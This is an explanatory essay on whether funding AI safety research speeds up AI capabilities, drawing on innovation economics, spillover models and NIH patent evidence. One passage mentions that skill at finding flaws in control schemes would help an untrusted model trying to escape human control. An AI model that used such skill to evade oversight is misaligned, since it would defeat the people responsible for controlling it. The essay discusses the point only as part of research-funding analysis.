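# Can AI safety research be sped up without speeding up AI capabilities?

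## What counts as safety research spilling over into capabilities?

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Much of it takes place in the same companies, universities and conferences as research that makes AI systems more powerful, and the two share many methods, so a result from one can help the other. Someone who funds safety research may therefore unintentionally speed up AI progress in general. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether it does harm.

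"Capabilities" means what an AI system can do across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding and planning, regardless of what it is used for. Safety research has three main technical branches. Alignment research tries to make a model behave as people intend, often through further training. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Evaluation research tests models for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. Work is called safety research because of its stated aim, so a safety research project can do little for safety.

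Economists call it a spillover when research in one field benefits another field that did not pay for it. Leakage here means a spillover from safety research to capabilities. Separability is how far safety research can advance without advancing capabilities or needing capability advances first.

People in the field also use the looser term "dual-use". Nuclear technology is dual-use because the same technology can produce electricity or bombs. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes another sense, in which research is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. Leakage is closer to this second sense. For example, a tool for reading a model's internal workings may help someone build a more capable model.

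The idea of steering the order in which technologies arrive is older than today's AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks (risks that could permanently destroy humanity's potential). He thought it close to impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial value, because many independent powers could develop it and no ban would be fully effective. But people can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes in what order. Bostrom wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. According to the wiki entry *Differential progress* (2022), he offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) later recast the idea as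 a tool of innovation policy. Its model case is climate change, where the early arrival of low-emission technologies can limit the damage.

In AI safety, differential progress has come to mean, more narrowly, that safety improves by more than it would have from capability growth alone. This definition leaves out Bostrom's call to delay dangerous technologies, and it requires a baseline. To claim differential progress, a researcher has to know how safe the next, more capable model would have been anyway.

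### Models A, B and C

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to catastrophic risk for machine-learning researchers, provides the most common way to picture that baseline. Model A has a score on a safety test and a score for general capabilities. One method raises only A's safety score, producing model B. Another raises both scores, producing model C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A scores 50 for both safety and capabilities, B scores 60 for safety and 50 for capabilities, and C scores 60 for both. A paper that reported only safety scores would rank B and C as equals. But if ordinary models with a capabilities score of 60 already tend to score 60 for safety, C is no safer than the model a developer would have had by ignoring safety and building a stronger system. If those ordinary models tend to score 55 for safety, five points of C's ten-point safety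 gain over A are differential progress, and the other five came with the added capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's gain in general ability a "capabilities externality". They ask safety researchers to report two measurements for every method: its effect on the safety goal, and its effect on some correlate of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Their worked case is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. More accurate image models are generally better at it by default, yet the authors found that researchers could improve detection without simply raising accuracy. (The rank correlation between a safety score and general capabilities across many models is known as a capabilities correlation.)

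Some parts of a safety goal can add to general capabilities while others do not. In their analysis, truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration (being only as confident as one's accuracy warrants) and honesty. Greater accuracy adds to general capabilities, so they advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty.

The chart compares models only at the time a researcher tests a method. It doesn't show what happens when another laboratory adapts the idea a year later or an engineer changes jobs. Those cases also count as leakage, so a method can look like B on the chart and still leak.

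### Four routes of leakage

Safety research spills over into capabilities most directly when others reuse its ideas and methods. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Some researchers treat modelling human preferences as a safety goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that developers apply the same training to summarisation, question answering and code generation, and that users tend to prefer smarter models.

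Safety work can also make products more useful, which attracts customers and investment even if the underlying model gains no new capabilities. The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the example of a robot house-cleaner. Getting it to clean the way its owner wants is essentially an alignment problem, and nobody will want the robot until engineers solve it. Solving it makes the robot safer but also creates a market for it, and the revenue can fund a more capable robot.

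People and tools also move between safety and capabilities research. In a comment on the 2026 LessWrong post *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, one researcher observed that much alignment research resembles ordinary AI development: coding experiments, configuring computer chips to get results quickly, and running statistics. Someone who learns these skills on a safety grant can use them at an AI company the following year and can bring the experiment software along. In the other direction, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 update from the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, encourages staff at frontier AI companies to start their own safety projects and mentions higher salaries to compete for top talent.

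Finally, developers may respond to lower risk by moving faster. A company might hold back a model until its rate of dangerous answers falls below a set limit. A better filter would let the company meet that limit, and release the model, sooner. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because a protective measure has made each step safer. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed a related objection, that safety work could create a false sense of security and so bring deployment forward. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort at all, and that the field should guard against the problem later.

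Safety research often uses the results of capabilities research. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses broad data, made models more accurate and also improved several measures of robustness and monitoring. Some people go further and argue that important safety problems cannot be studied until stronger models exist. This dependence isn't leakage, but it makes the two kinds of research harder to separate, because a safety project that leaks nothing might still have to wait for a better model.

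### Gross and net leakage

Gross leakage is all the capability progress that uses a piece of safety research. Net leakage leaves out what others would soon have discovered anyway. If C₁(t) is the level of capabilities at time t with the research and C₀(t) is the level without it, net leakage at time t is C₁(t) − C₀(t).

Suppose a safety team publishes a training method in January, every developer adopts it, and a commercial laboratory would otherwise have found it in July. Gross leakage is the full gain from the method for as long as anyone uses it. Net leakage is the gain during the six-month lead, after which capabilities are where they would have been anyway, unless developers used the lead to build something further. Nobody observes C₀(t), the path capabilities would have taken without the publication, so every estimate of net leakage is partly a guess.

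The researcher who replied to *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* relies heavily on this distinction, which the reply calls "capabilities redundancies". The researcher argues that AI companies already try so hard to make models good at AI research that outsiders can hardly add to the effort. If a new, general training technique works, other researchers or a later AI model will find it. The researcher builds datasets to improve models' philosophical reasoning and so has some stake in the answer, but the argument does not depend on that.

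By the same logic, according to the reply, an outsider's contribution to an ability may count almost in full when no company is trying to build that ability, because little of the work is redundant. The reply's example is skill at finding flaws in control schemes, the arrangements that keep an untrusted model from doing damage. This skill would help a model that was trying to escape human control, but it has little commercial value. Its gross leakage into ordinary products might therefore be close to nothing while its net effect on danger was large.

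A fair comparison also subtracts the safety research that would have happened without the grant. Companies have reason to pay for safety work that improves their products, so some of it would happen without outside money. Funding such work may add little to either capabilities or safety, because little of the research depends on the grant.

### Why people disagree about whether leakage is bad

Part of the disagreement is about whether capabilities are already advancing too fast. For those who think they are, leakage leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of work), argues that if progress doubles in speed, researchers have half as long to study the safety of each generation of models before its successor replaces it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds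 that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, so a general speed-up could leave safeguards behind.

Hendrycks and Mazeika take a more neutral position. They regard capabilities as neither good nor bad in themselves, and as something humanity will eventually need to reach its full potential. Greater ability can help a model avoid mistakes, but it can also make the model more destructive in the wrong hands. The textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models, which are better at avoiding harmful answers when they are more capable but may also become better at deceiving people. Someone who expects large benefits from AI and small risks will see leakage into capabilities as a bonus in addition to any safety gains.

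Another reason to tolerate some spillover is that it can help safety methods get adopted. Developers choose safety features partly by weighing costs against benefits, so a feature that also improves the product is an easy choice. A method with no commercial benefit may contribute nothing to capabilities but also go unused.

There is also a factual dispute about how far researchers can improve one skill in a model without improving the rest. The LessWrong post argues that AI systems fall short at safety research and at AI development for the same reasons: they judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual reasoning, and are unreliable where no answer key exists. Improving any of these would speed up both. The post cites the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a narrow trick for drawing out reasoning but turned out to work very broadly. The reply treats that case as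 an exception, and compares philosophy with Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. A speaker could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it better at debating ethics in English. The post's author thinks most disagreement on the subject comes down to this question, and would change position if shown examples of researchers improving narrow abilities with methods that did not carry over to other domains.

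Even work that only tries to predict what models will be able to do has raised concern. In *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, one respondent worried that advances in dual-use capabilities could offset the safety benefits of such forecasting.

### How large the field is

Safety research has grown quickly since 2020. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a critique of the field's neglect of anti-Black racism, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from the main tracks of ten machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model sorted each paper by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, and a second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side note. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Their share began to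 climb steeply after 2023, rising from 1.5% that year to 4.0% in 2024.

Of the 2,182 safety papers in the whole period, 35% dealt with interpretability, 19% with red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% with alignment training. Only 11 papers were mainly about dangerous-capability evaluations. That count probably understates how much of this work is done, since it excludes company reports, preprints and blog posts.

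The totals also depend on how safety research is defined. Silva used a narrow definition, centred on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, and classified general robustness work separately. When a second language model judged whether safety was central to a paper, it agreed with the first 85% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only moderate (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect). A human reviewer agreed with the first model in 29 of 34 disputed cases. The growth is far too large to be explained by errors of this kind, but the exact share in any one year is less certain.

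Funding is another measure. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) uses a broader figure for Coefficient Giving. Its estimates for all listed funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders sometimes give through one another.

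OpenAI alone spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to audited figures reported by the Financial Times and cited in 金融界's *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). That is more than thirty times the combined total for the safety funders that year. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure includes its own safety research and the funders' total excludes companies' own safety spending, but it suggests that philanthropic safety research is unlikely to add much to capabilities through volume alone. If the leakage is large, it more likely comes from a few methods that many developers copy, and a method's cost is a poor guide to how widely it will spread.

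## When does funding one line of research also advance another?

Funding research in one field can produce ideas that another field uses. It can also change what researchers earn in each field, and so where they choose to work. Economists study both effects as part of directed technical change, which explains why some technologies attract research and others don't. Many of their examples come from energy, where clean and dirty technologies compete, which is only partly comparable to AI safety.

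### What draws researchers to a field

In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu describes two opposing effects on the direction of innovation. A price effect draws innovation towards scarce inputs, because goods made with them sell for more, so better ways of making those goods are more profitable. A market-size effect draws innovation towards abundant inputs, because more people will use the result. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch from one input to the other when relative prices change. If they switch easily, scarcity raises prices little, so the market-size effect is stronger and research favours the abundant input.

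*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied this reasoning to climate policy. In its model, the economy makes one final product from a clean input and a dirty input, such as renewable and fossil energy. At the start of each period, every scientist chooses to work in either the clean or the dirty sector. A scientist who succeeds improves one kind of machine by a fixed proportion and earns the profits from it for one period. Each improvement builds on the sector's existing machines.

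Scientists go where they expect the higher profit. With 1 for the clean sector and 2 for the dirty sector, the condition is:

Π₁/Π₂ = (η₁/η₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(1/(1−α)) × (L₁/L₂) × (A₁/A₂)

- Π is the profit a scientist can expect in the sector.
- η is the chance that a scientist's project succeeds.
- p is the price of what the sector produces, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of machines as opposed to labour in production. This factor is the price effect.
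- L is the number of workers in the sector, who will use the better machines. This factor is the market-size effect.
- A is the average quality of the sector's machines at the end of the previous period. This factor is the pull of past knowledge.

If the ratio is above one, clean research pays better. But prices and employment themselves depend on how good the machines are. When the authors work this through, the condition becomes, to a close approximation:

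Π₁/Π₂ ≈ (η₁/η₂) × (A₁/A₂)^((1−α)(ε−1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between the clean and dirty inputs. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (The exact version has another factor for progress during the current period, but this factor is close to 1 when that progress is small.)

How much clean research earns relative to dirty research depends heavily on ε. In an invented example, α is one third, projects in both sectors are equally likely to succeed, and clean machines are a tenth as good as dirty ones. If ε is 4, the exponent is 2 and clean research earns one hundredth of what dirty research earns, which drives researchers away from it. If ε is 0.5, the exponent is −1/3 and clean research earns about 2.2 times as much as dirty research, so the same technological gap attracts researchers to it.

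### When a temporary subsidy is enough

Acemoglu and colleagues think it is more realistic to treat clean and dirty energy as substitutes. In that case, without intervention, all scientists in the model work on dirty technology. Dirty technology improves while clean technology does not, so the next scientist has even more reason to work on dirty technology. *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that real firms show this kind of path dependence.

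A government can break the pattern by subsidising the profits of clean research. In the example with ε at 4, the subsidy would initially have to multiply those profits by about a hundred. While it lasts, every scientist works on clean technology and the quality gap closes. If a fully staffed sector improves by 5% a year, clean machines need about 48 years to go from a tenth of the dirty machines' quality to slightly above it. After that, clean research is more profitable even without the subsidy, so the subsidy can end. If the government waited until the gap was twentyfold, the subsidy would have to last about 62 years. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore argue for acting early, even though they are optimistic about the long run.

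Moving the scientists doesn't always prevent the damage, however. If ε is between 1 and 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in this example, dirty production keeps growing even after every scientist has left the dirty sector. With ε at 1.2 and clean machines improving by 5% a year, dirty production grows by about 1% a year. If ε is at least 1.5, dirty production eventually stops growing, and a temporary subsidy prevents an environmental disaster, provided the environment starts in good enough condition.

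Clean research helps the dirty sector even when it passes on no ideas. Better clean machines make the final product cheaper, and dirty producers use that product to build their own machines. Safety methods that attract customers can help capabilities in a similar way.

When the two inputs are complements, scientists work on whichever sector is behind until it catches up, then on both. A temporary subsidy no longer affects how they divide between the sectors in the long run. Growth also requires ever more of the dirty input, so the only way to avoid disaster in this version of the model is to stop growing.

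### How well safety fits the model

Most safety research complements AI capabilities rather than replacing them. For example, a method for detecting deception in a model is useless without a model to apply it to. Clean energy is different because it can substitute for dirty energy, as when solar panels replace some coal. The optimistic result about temporary subsidies applies to substitutes, so it doesn't carry over to most safety research.

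Some safety research does aim at a substitute, such as a different way of building AI that would do the same jobs and be easier to control. A design that is probably safer can still fall behind, as happened in nuclear power. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) cites historical work by Cowan on the choice between heavy-water and light-water reactors. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. But the light-water design went into nuclear submarines, private companies then invested in it for civilian power, and other designs lagged behind. A temporary subsidy for a rival AI design could make sense for the reasons Acemoglu and colleagues give, if the design could eventually compete on its own.

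If add-on safety research and capabilities are complements, safety should be scarce and valuable when capabilities are far ahead, and researchers should move into it as long as somebody pays for the work. Companies will pay for safety work that improves their products, but they have less reason to pay for reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

In the example with ε at 0.5, safety research earned 2.2 times as much as capabilities research. If safety researchers receive only a fifth of that profit, because most of the people who benefit pay nothing, the figure drops to about 0.4 and researchers stay in capabilities. A funder could reverse this by multiplying the pay for safety research by about 2.3. But as safety caught up, it would become less scarce and the market would pay less for it. By the time the two fields were level, the funder would have to multiply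 the pay by five. Success therefore makes the subsidy more expensive when safety is a complement without a proper market, whereas it would make a subsidy unnecessary if the two fields were substitutes.

The model's most pessimistic conclusion, that damage rises with growth when growth needs both clean and dirty inputs, doesn't carry over to AI either. It depends on the assumption that clean machines do nothing to reduce the damage from dirty ones. Safety research, like a filter on a chimney, is intended to reduce the harm from each unit of output. If the use of capable AI grows by 5% a year and the harm per unit of use falls by 6%, total harm falls by about 1% a year. The model can't be used to predict whether safety research can keep up that pace, because that depends on facts about AI.

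Acemoglu and colleagues found that the best policy combines a tax on emissions with a subsidy for clean research, and this result applies fairly well to AI. A tax alone could redirect research, but it would have to be so high that it distorted production. Making AI developers pay for harm would help create the missing market for safety, and grants could then focus on research that this market would still neglect.

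### Ideas that cross between fields

In the basic 2012 model, funding clean research slows dirty research because the number of scientists is fixed, so anyone who joins one sector has to leave the other. A safety grant used to hire an engineer away from a capabilities team could likewise slow capabilities research (negative leakage), although people disagree about whether there are enough safety researchers for this to matter.

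In the model, each sector also builds only on its own past technology. Acemoglu and colleagues thought this natural for energy, where better fossil-fuel technology doesn't directly become better renewable technology. They note that their main results still hold with some spillover between sectors, as long as a very advanced clean sector can progress using only its own knowledge. AI safety and capabilities share far more methods than the two energy sectors do, so a model of them needs a spillover term.

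Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, provides one. The technology N₁ of the first field grows each year by:

η₁ × N₁^((1+δ)/2) × N₂^((1−δ)/2) × S₁

S₁ is the number of scientists in the first field, η₁ is their productivity, and N₂ is the technology of the second field. δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures path dependence. When δ is 1, a field builds only on its own past work, and when δ is 0, it builds equally on past work in both fields. The second field follows the same rule with the labels swapped.

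For example, if δ is 0.8, the exponents are 0.9 and 0.1. With the same number of scientists, doubling safety knowledge then speeds up capabilities research by about 7%, and doubling capabilities knowledge does the same for safety research. The smaller field gains more. If safety has a hundredth of the knowledge that capabilities has, its annual percentage growth is about 58% higher than if the two fields had equal knowledge. Using the same exponents for both fields is a simplifying assumption, and safety research may not help capabilities research as much as capabilities research helps it.

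Spillovers also weaken lock-in. In Acemoglu's model, both fields keep advancing if δ is below 1/σ, where σ is a version of the elasticity of substitution. Above that level, one field almost always ends up with all the research. If the fields are complements, σ is below 1, so 1/σ is above 1. Since δ is at most 1, both fields then always keep advancing. Lock-in is therefore mainly a danger for safety research that tries to replace the dominant way of building AI.

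In *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (2023), the economist Eric Donald extended the idea to a whole network of technologies. One of his examples is the first Tesla prototype, which engineers made by replacing a petrol car's combustion engine with batteries. He found that spillovers help lagging technologies catch up sooner but also limit how far any technology can eventually pull ahead. He estimated the network for American transport and electricity from patent citations. When his model included spillovers, it matched the actual progress of clean technology during the 2010s, whereas without them it wrongly predicted that dirty technology would become more entrenched. Even with spillovers, a carbon price of $51 and a 30% subsidy for clean innovation took more than 120 years in the model to produce half of their eventual effect.

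Donald's analysis of subsidies, which bears directly on leakage, distinguishes the knowledge a technology receives from the knowledge it sends out. Inventors already benefit from the knowledge they receive, so a subsidy should reward the knowledge they send out. If a carbon price covers the full damage from pollution, pollution has no further effect on the right subsidy. Clean technologies then get fairly small subsidies, because other fields make little use of their ideas. If the carbon price is too low, the subsidy must also reflect the innovation's effect on emissions, multiplied by the part of the damage the price doesn't cover.

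By this reasoning, if safety research also produces knowledge that is useful for capabilities, that is a reason to give it a larger grant. If that knowledge also adds to harm that developers don't pay for, the harm is a reason to give a smaller one. Which reason is stronger depends on how much of this harm one expects from more capable AI.

### Why research goes to the wrong projects

Acemoglu lists five reasons why markets may favour the wrong technologies. Some technologies cause harm that nobody pays for. Some have higher markups (profit margins over cost), which attract too much research. Researchers may prefer work that their colleagues find exciting, and he suggests that the AI community's admiration for systems that match human abilities leads to too much automation. Society may care about inequality when firms don't. Firms may also fail to coordinate on a better approach.

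He concentrates on harm and markups because researchers can measure them, so a government could correct for them without having to guess which technologies will succeed. If markups are equal and only the second technology causes unpaid harm, the socially best ratio N₂/N₁, divided by the ratio the market produces, is:

(1 − τ₂)^(σ/(1−δσ))

τ₂ is the share of the second technology's benefit that its unpaid harm cancels out. With δ at 0.5 and τ₂ at 0.2, the best ratio of capabilities to safety is about 14% below the market's if the technologies are complements with σ at 0.5, and 74% below if they are substitutes with σ at 1.5. The gap is larger for substitutes because research responds more strongly to any difference in rewards.

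So a given amount of unpriced harm distorts the mix less for complements than the energy comparison would suggest. But the size of the harm matters at least as much here as how the two fields are related. If a much larger harm cancelled nine tenths of the benefit of capabilities, the best ratio would be 78% below the market's even with σ at 0.5.

Competition between researchers distorts the choice of projects even if nobody is harmed. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) showed that firms race towards easy but less valuable projects. They also choose difficult projects for which they can keep more of the value, even if other projects would be better for society. Patents and prizes may produce the right amount of research without correcting its direction, because they reward only what somebody invented. To correct the direction, a policy would have to take account of inventions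 that firms could have made but didn't. Another version of the abstract, posted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), adds that patents and prizes may make society worse off than it would be with no innovation policy.

*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine worth 10 and a drug worth 6 during an epidemic. Once either exists, the other loses half its value. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total value of 13, and inventing the drug first gives 11. But the drug is easier to invent. If researchers can finish it twice as fast, working on it produces a value of 12 per unit of time, compared with 10 for the vaccine.

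Each firm that chooses the drug ignores that its choice makes a rival's vaccine less valuable. In the paper's formula, the resulting pull towards the drug is the difference in earnings, 2, multiplied by the number of competitors each firm faces. It is 2 with two firms and 20 with eleven. More money for the whole field attracts more firms, so research speeds up while its direction gets worse. The paper estimates that, in the first half of 2020, the best allocation would have had 74% more firms working on Covid-19 vaccines. Most of the shortfall came from firms being unable to keep the full value of a vaccine, but some came from racing.

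AI safety grants could have a similar effect if they reward whoever publishes first. Researchers would then have reason to choose quick projects over slow and important ones. If the quick projects are also closest to ordinary product development, a larger budget would increase leakage more than it increased useful safety work. The theory does not settle whether quick safety projects leak more.

### Choosing a direction when the harm is uncertain

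The cases so far assume that people know in advance which technology is harmful. Gans, whose work was prompted by the debate over regulating AI, studies two competing designs when nobody yet knows whether either will cause harm, and people mostly find out by using them. He finds that when the leading design turns out to be harmful, it can be better for a regulator to put more scientists on that design than to move them to the other one.

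The reason is that further research may raise the benefits of the design above its harm. Suppose each successful step of research adds 10 to a design's benefits, and a harmful design does 12 in damage. The harmful design isn't worth using after one step (10 − 12 = −2), but it is after two (20 − 12 = 8). The rival design hasn't advanced yet and may be equally harmful, so one step on it has an expected value of 10 minus 12 times the probability of harm. If that probability is more than one in six, this value is below 8, and a second step on the design already known to be harmful has the higher expected value. Gans calls choosing that second step "doubling down."

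The calculation depends on the damage staying at 12 while the design improves. Many people worry instead that more capable AI systems can do more damage. If a design does 1.2 of damage for every 1 of benefit, the first step leaves society 2 worse off and the second leaves it 4 worse off, so the benefit never catches up with the harm. Gans considers this version only briefly, because it removes the trade-off that interests him. In his main model, leakage into capabilities can thus turn a harmful technology into a useful one, but it can make matters worse when harm grows with capability.

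He also compares four policies: holding users liable for harm after it happens, taxing a design once people know it is harmful, banning its use, and banning research on it. Under his main assumptions, they rank in that order from best to worst, with ties in some cases. A research ban does worst because people can keep using the existing harmful version. Liability does best because it makes everyone take suspected harm into account, whereas the tax affects only designs known to be harmful.

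That ranking applies to moderate harm. If the damage outweighs the benefits of even two steps of progress, the case for bans becomes stronger. Liability also works poorly when the responsible party can't pay for the damage, as is likely in a catastrophe. Another of Gans's variations may be more useful to a funder. If scientists can discover harm in the laboratory before anyone adopts a technology, there is more reason to be cautious about adoption, and research that looks for harm, as much evaluation research does, becomes more valuable.

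### A break-even example

These models describe whole economies. A funder who is considering one grant and worries that AI will become dangerous at some level of capability can more simply ask whether the grant would leave researchers knowing more about safety when AI reaches that level than they would have known without it.

In an invented example, safety knowledge scores 10 and grows by 1 a year. Capabilities score 1,000, grow by 50 a year and become dangerous at 1,200. Without a grant, capabilities reach the danger point in four years, when safety is at 14. A grant now adds 1 to safety but also adds 5 to capabilities, which then reach the danger point in 3.9 years. Safety is at 14.9 by then, because the grant added 1 but left 0.1 years less for safety to grow.

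In general, the gain in safety at the danger point is g − sL/c, where g is what the grant adds to safety, L is the leakage, and s and c are the yearly growth of safety and capabilities. If g and s are both 1 and c is 50, the gain disappears only when L reaches 50, ten times the leakage assumed above. At that point the grant adds one year's worth of safety progress but also shortens the time available by one year. The break-even level depends on the rates of progress but not on the starting scores or the danger point, as long as the danger point is far enough away.

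Repeating the grant every year doesn't change the break-even level. A programme that adds 1 to safety and 5 to capabilities each year brings the danger point forward to about 3.6 years and raises safety to about 17.3. The benefit would disappear if leakage into capabilities rose to 50 a year.

This comfortable margin depends on safety research growing by the same amount each year. Suppose it instead speeds up as the danger point approaches, perhaps because more people take the problem seriously, and adds 1 unit in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. Leakage then takes time away from the end of the period, when safety research is most productive.

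| Case | Years to the danger point | Safety there, constant growth | Safety there, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| Grant, no leakage | 4.0 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| Grant, leakage of 5 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 25.2 |
| Grant, leakage of 50 | 3.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |

With accelerating growth, the gain from the grant falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and disappears once leakage reaches 6.25. Someone who expects most safety progress to come late therefore has reason to worry about leaks that would hardly matter if progress were steady. Someone who expects safety research to slow down has less reason to worry about leaks.

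The calculation should include only net leakage, meaning capabilities gains that would not have happened without the grant. If others would have found the same 5 points by the third year, the grant's full gain of 1 remains. A spillover that continues every year can be added in the same way. With Acemoglu's formula and δ at 0.8, raising safety knowledge from 10 to 11 speeds up capabilities by about 0.5 points a year at first, adding less than 2 points over the four years.

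Another strong assumption in the example is that AI becomes dangerous at a single point. If harm rises gradually with capability, even a small speedup in capabilities from safety research brings some harm forward, and a funder would have to add up the harm over time instead of checking safety on one date. The example also leaves out developers who move faster in response to better safety or to each other.

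Finally, every grant in the example leaks the same small amount, but research results often have heavy tails, with a few discoveries accounting for most of the effect. Suppose 99 grants in 100 leak nothing and one leaks 500, so the average is still 5. At constant growth, safety reaches 15 in the 99 cases. In the remaining case, capabilities pass the danger point immediately, when safety is at 11 rather than the 14 it would have reached without a grant. A funder who reviewed 30 past grants would have about a three-in-four chance of finding no leakage.

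## How far do research spillovers reach in other fields?

We can work out in theory how much leakage would cancel the benefit of a safety grant, but estimating how much to expect requires data. The best measurements come from fields such as medicine and energy, where governments have funded research for decades and companies patent much of what they build on it. In two large US grant programmes, most of the resulting patents were either outside the area the funder was targeting or held by firms that had received no grant.

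### How economists measure spillovers

Economists most often measure research spillovers by following citations. A patent has to list the earlier patents it builds on, and many also list scientific papers. Papers usually name the grants that funded them, so an economist can trace an invention back to a particular grant, even if the invention came twenty years later in another field.

However, a citation is weak evidence that the inventor learned something from the cited work. Patent examiners add many of the citations between patents, sometimes to work the inventor never read. They add fewer of the citations to scientific papers, so those are more reliable. Citations also miss what people pass on by changing jobs or talking at conferences, and what they learn from others' failures. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a firm that abandons a line of research, whose rivals then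 learn for free that the line isn't worth pursuing. Citations also don't show whether the invention would have existed anyway, so citation counts are closer to measuring gross leakage than net leakage.

Another method infers spillovers from how similar firms are. The economist Adam Jaffe measured technological distance using the classes into which patent offices sort each firm's patents. The proximity of firms i and j is:

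Σ SᵢₖSⱼₖ / √(Σ Sᵢₖ² × Σ Sⱼₖ²)

Sᵢₖ is the share of firm i's patents that fall in class k, and the sums run over all classes. Proximity ranges from 0 for two firms with no class in common to 1 for two firms with the same mix of patents. If one firm has 80% of its patents in batteries and 20% in software, and another has the reverse, their proximity is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. Economists multiply each firm's research spending by its proximity to the firm they are studying. If the second firm spends $100 million on research, it adds about $47 million to the pool of outside research that the first can draw on. *Revolutionizing pharmaceutical innovation*, a study of drug companies in China, uses patent shares this way. If firms with larger pools do better, economists take this as a sign of spillovers.

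A neighbour's research can also hurt a firm by giving a competitor a better product. In 2013, the economists Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen added a second measure of proximity, based on the markets in which firms sell, to separate the benefit of shared knowledge from the harm of competition. But the method doesn't track ideas moving from one firm to another. Two neighbouring firms may both do well because a university's discovery helped them. The index also can't fall below zero, although *Competition and private R&D investment* points out that theory allows negative values.

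Natural experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect. Funders usually favour promising areas, which would have produced more inventions even without the money. But funding rules sometimes give one area more than another for reasons that have little to do with promise, and the difference in later inventions is then a fair estimate of the money's effect. Such studies measure the effect of a little extra money. They provide less evidence about a programme's best projects, which would have been funded anyway, or about scientists who enter a field because they expect its budget to grow.

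### Grants for health research

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found a rule of this kind at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of research. The NIH has 27 institutes and centres, most devoted to a disease or a part of the body. About 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic, score and rank applications. Each institute must then fund its applications in order of rank until its money runs out.

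In the paper's illustration, the National Cancer Institute has ten applications close to its cutoff, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology, each for $2 million. If the institute chose five of the ten at random, each topic would get $5 million on average. Instead, it funds two on cell signalling and three on tumour physiology, which gives cell signalling $1 million less than that average and tumour physiology $1 million more. The two sets of applications have the same average scores, and the difference comes from the way the institute has to merge the rankings of two committees.

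Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific topic and year, using 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005. They used the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff. A windfall in one year did not predict higher funding in the years around it, as it should have if windfalls had simply gone to promising topics.

An extra $10 million for a research area led private companies to obtain about 2.7 more patents, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0 to 5.3. A comparison that used all differences in funding, not only the windfalls, gave a more precise estimate of 3.6, but it is more open to the objection that funding goes to areas that already look promising.

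More than half of the effect was on diseases other than the one that received the money. The same $10 million produced about 1.4 extra patents for the funded disease and 2.2 for others. These add up to more than the total of 2.7, so they aren't exact shares. The NIH mostly pays for basic research, which often applies to many diseases. For example, the Cancer Institute might fund a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps people who study ageing. Earlier researchers looked for results only in the funded disease, so they missed about half of the effect.

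Public money might also replace research that companies would have paid for themselves, which economists call crowding out. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues counted all company patents that built on research similar to the NIH's, whether or not they cited an NIH-funded study. If crowding out were complete, this total would not have risen. It rose by 2.7, slightly more than the 2.3 extra patents that directly cited NIH-funded work. Any crowding out was therefore probably smaller than the extra research that the grants encouraged.

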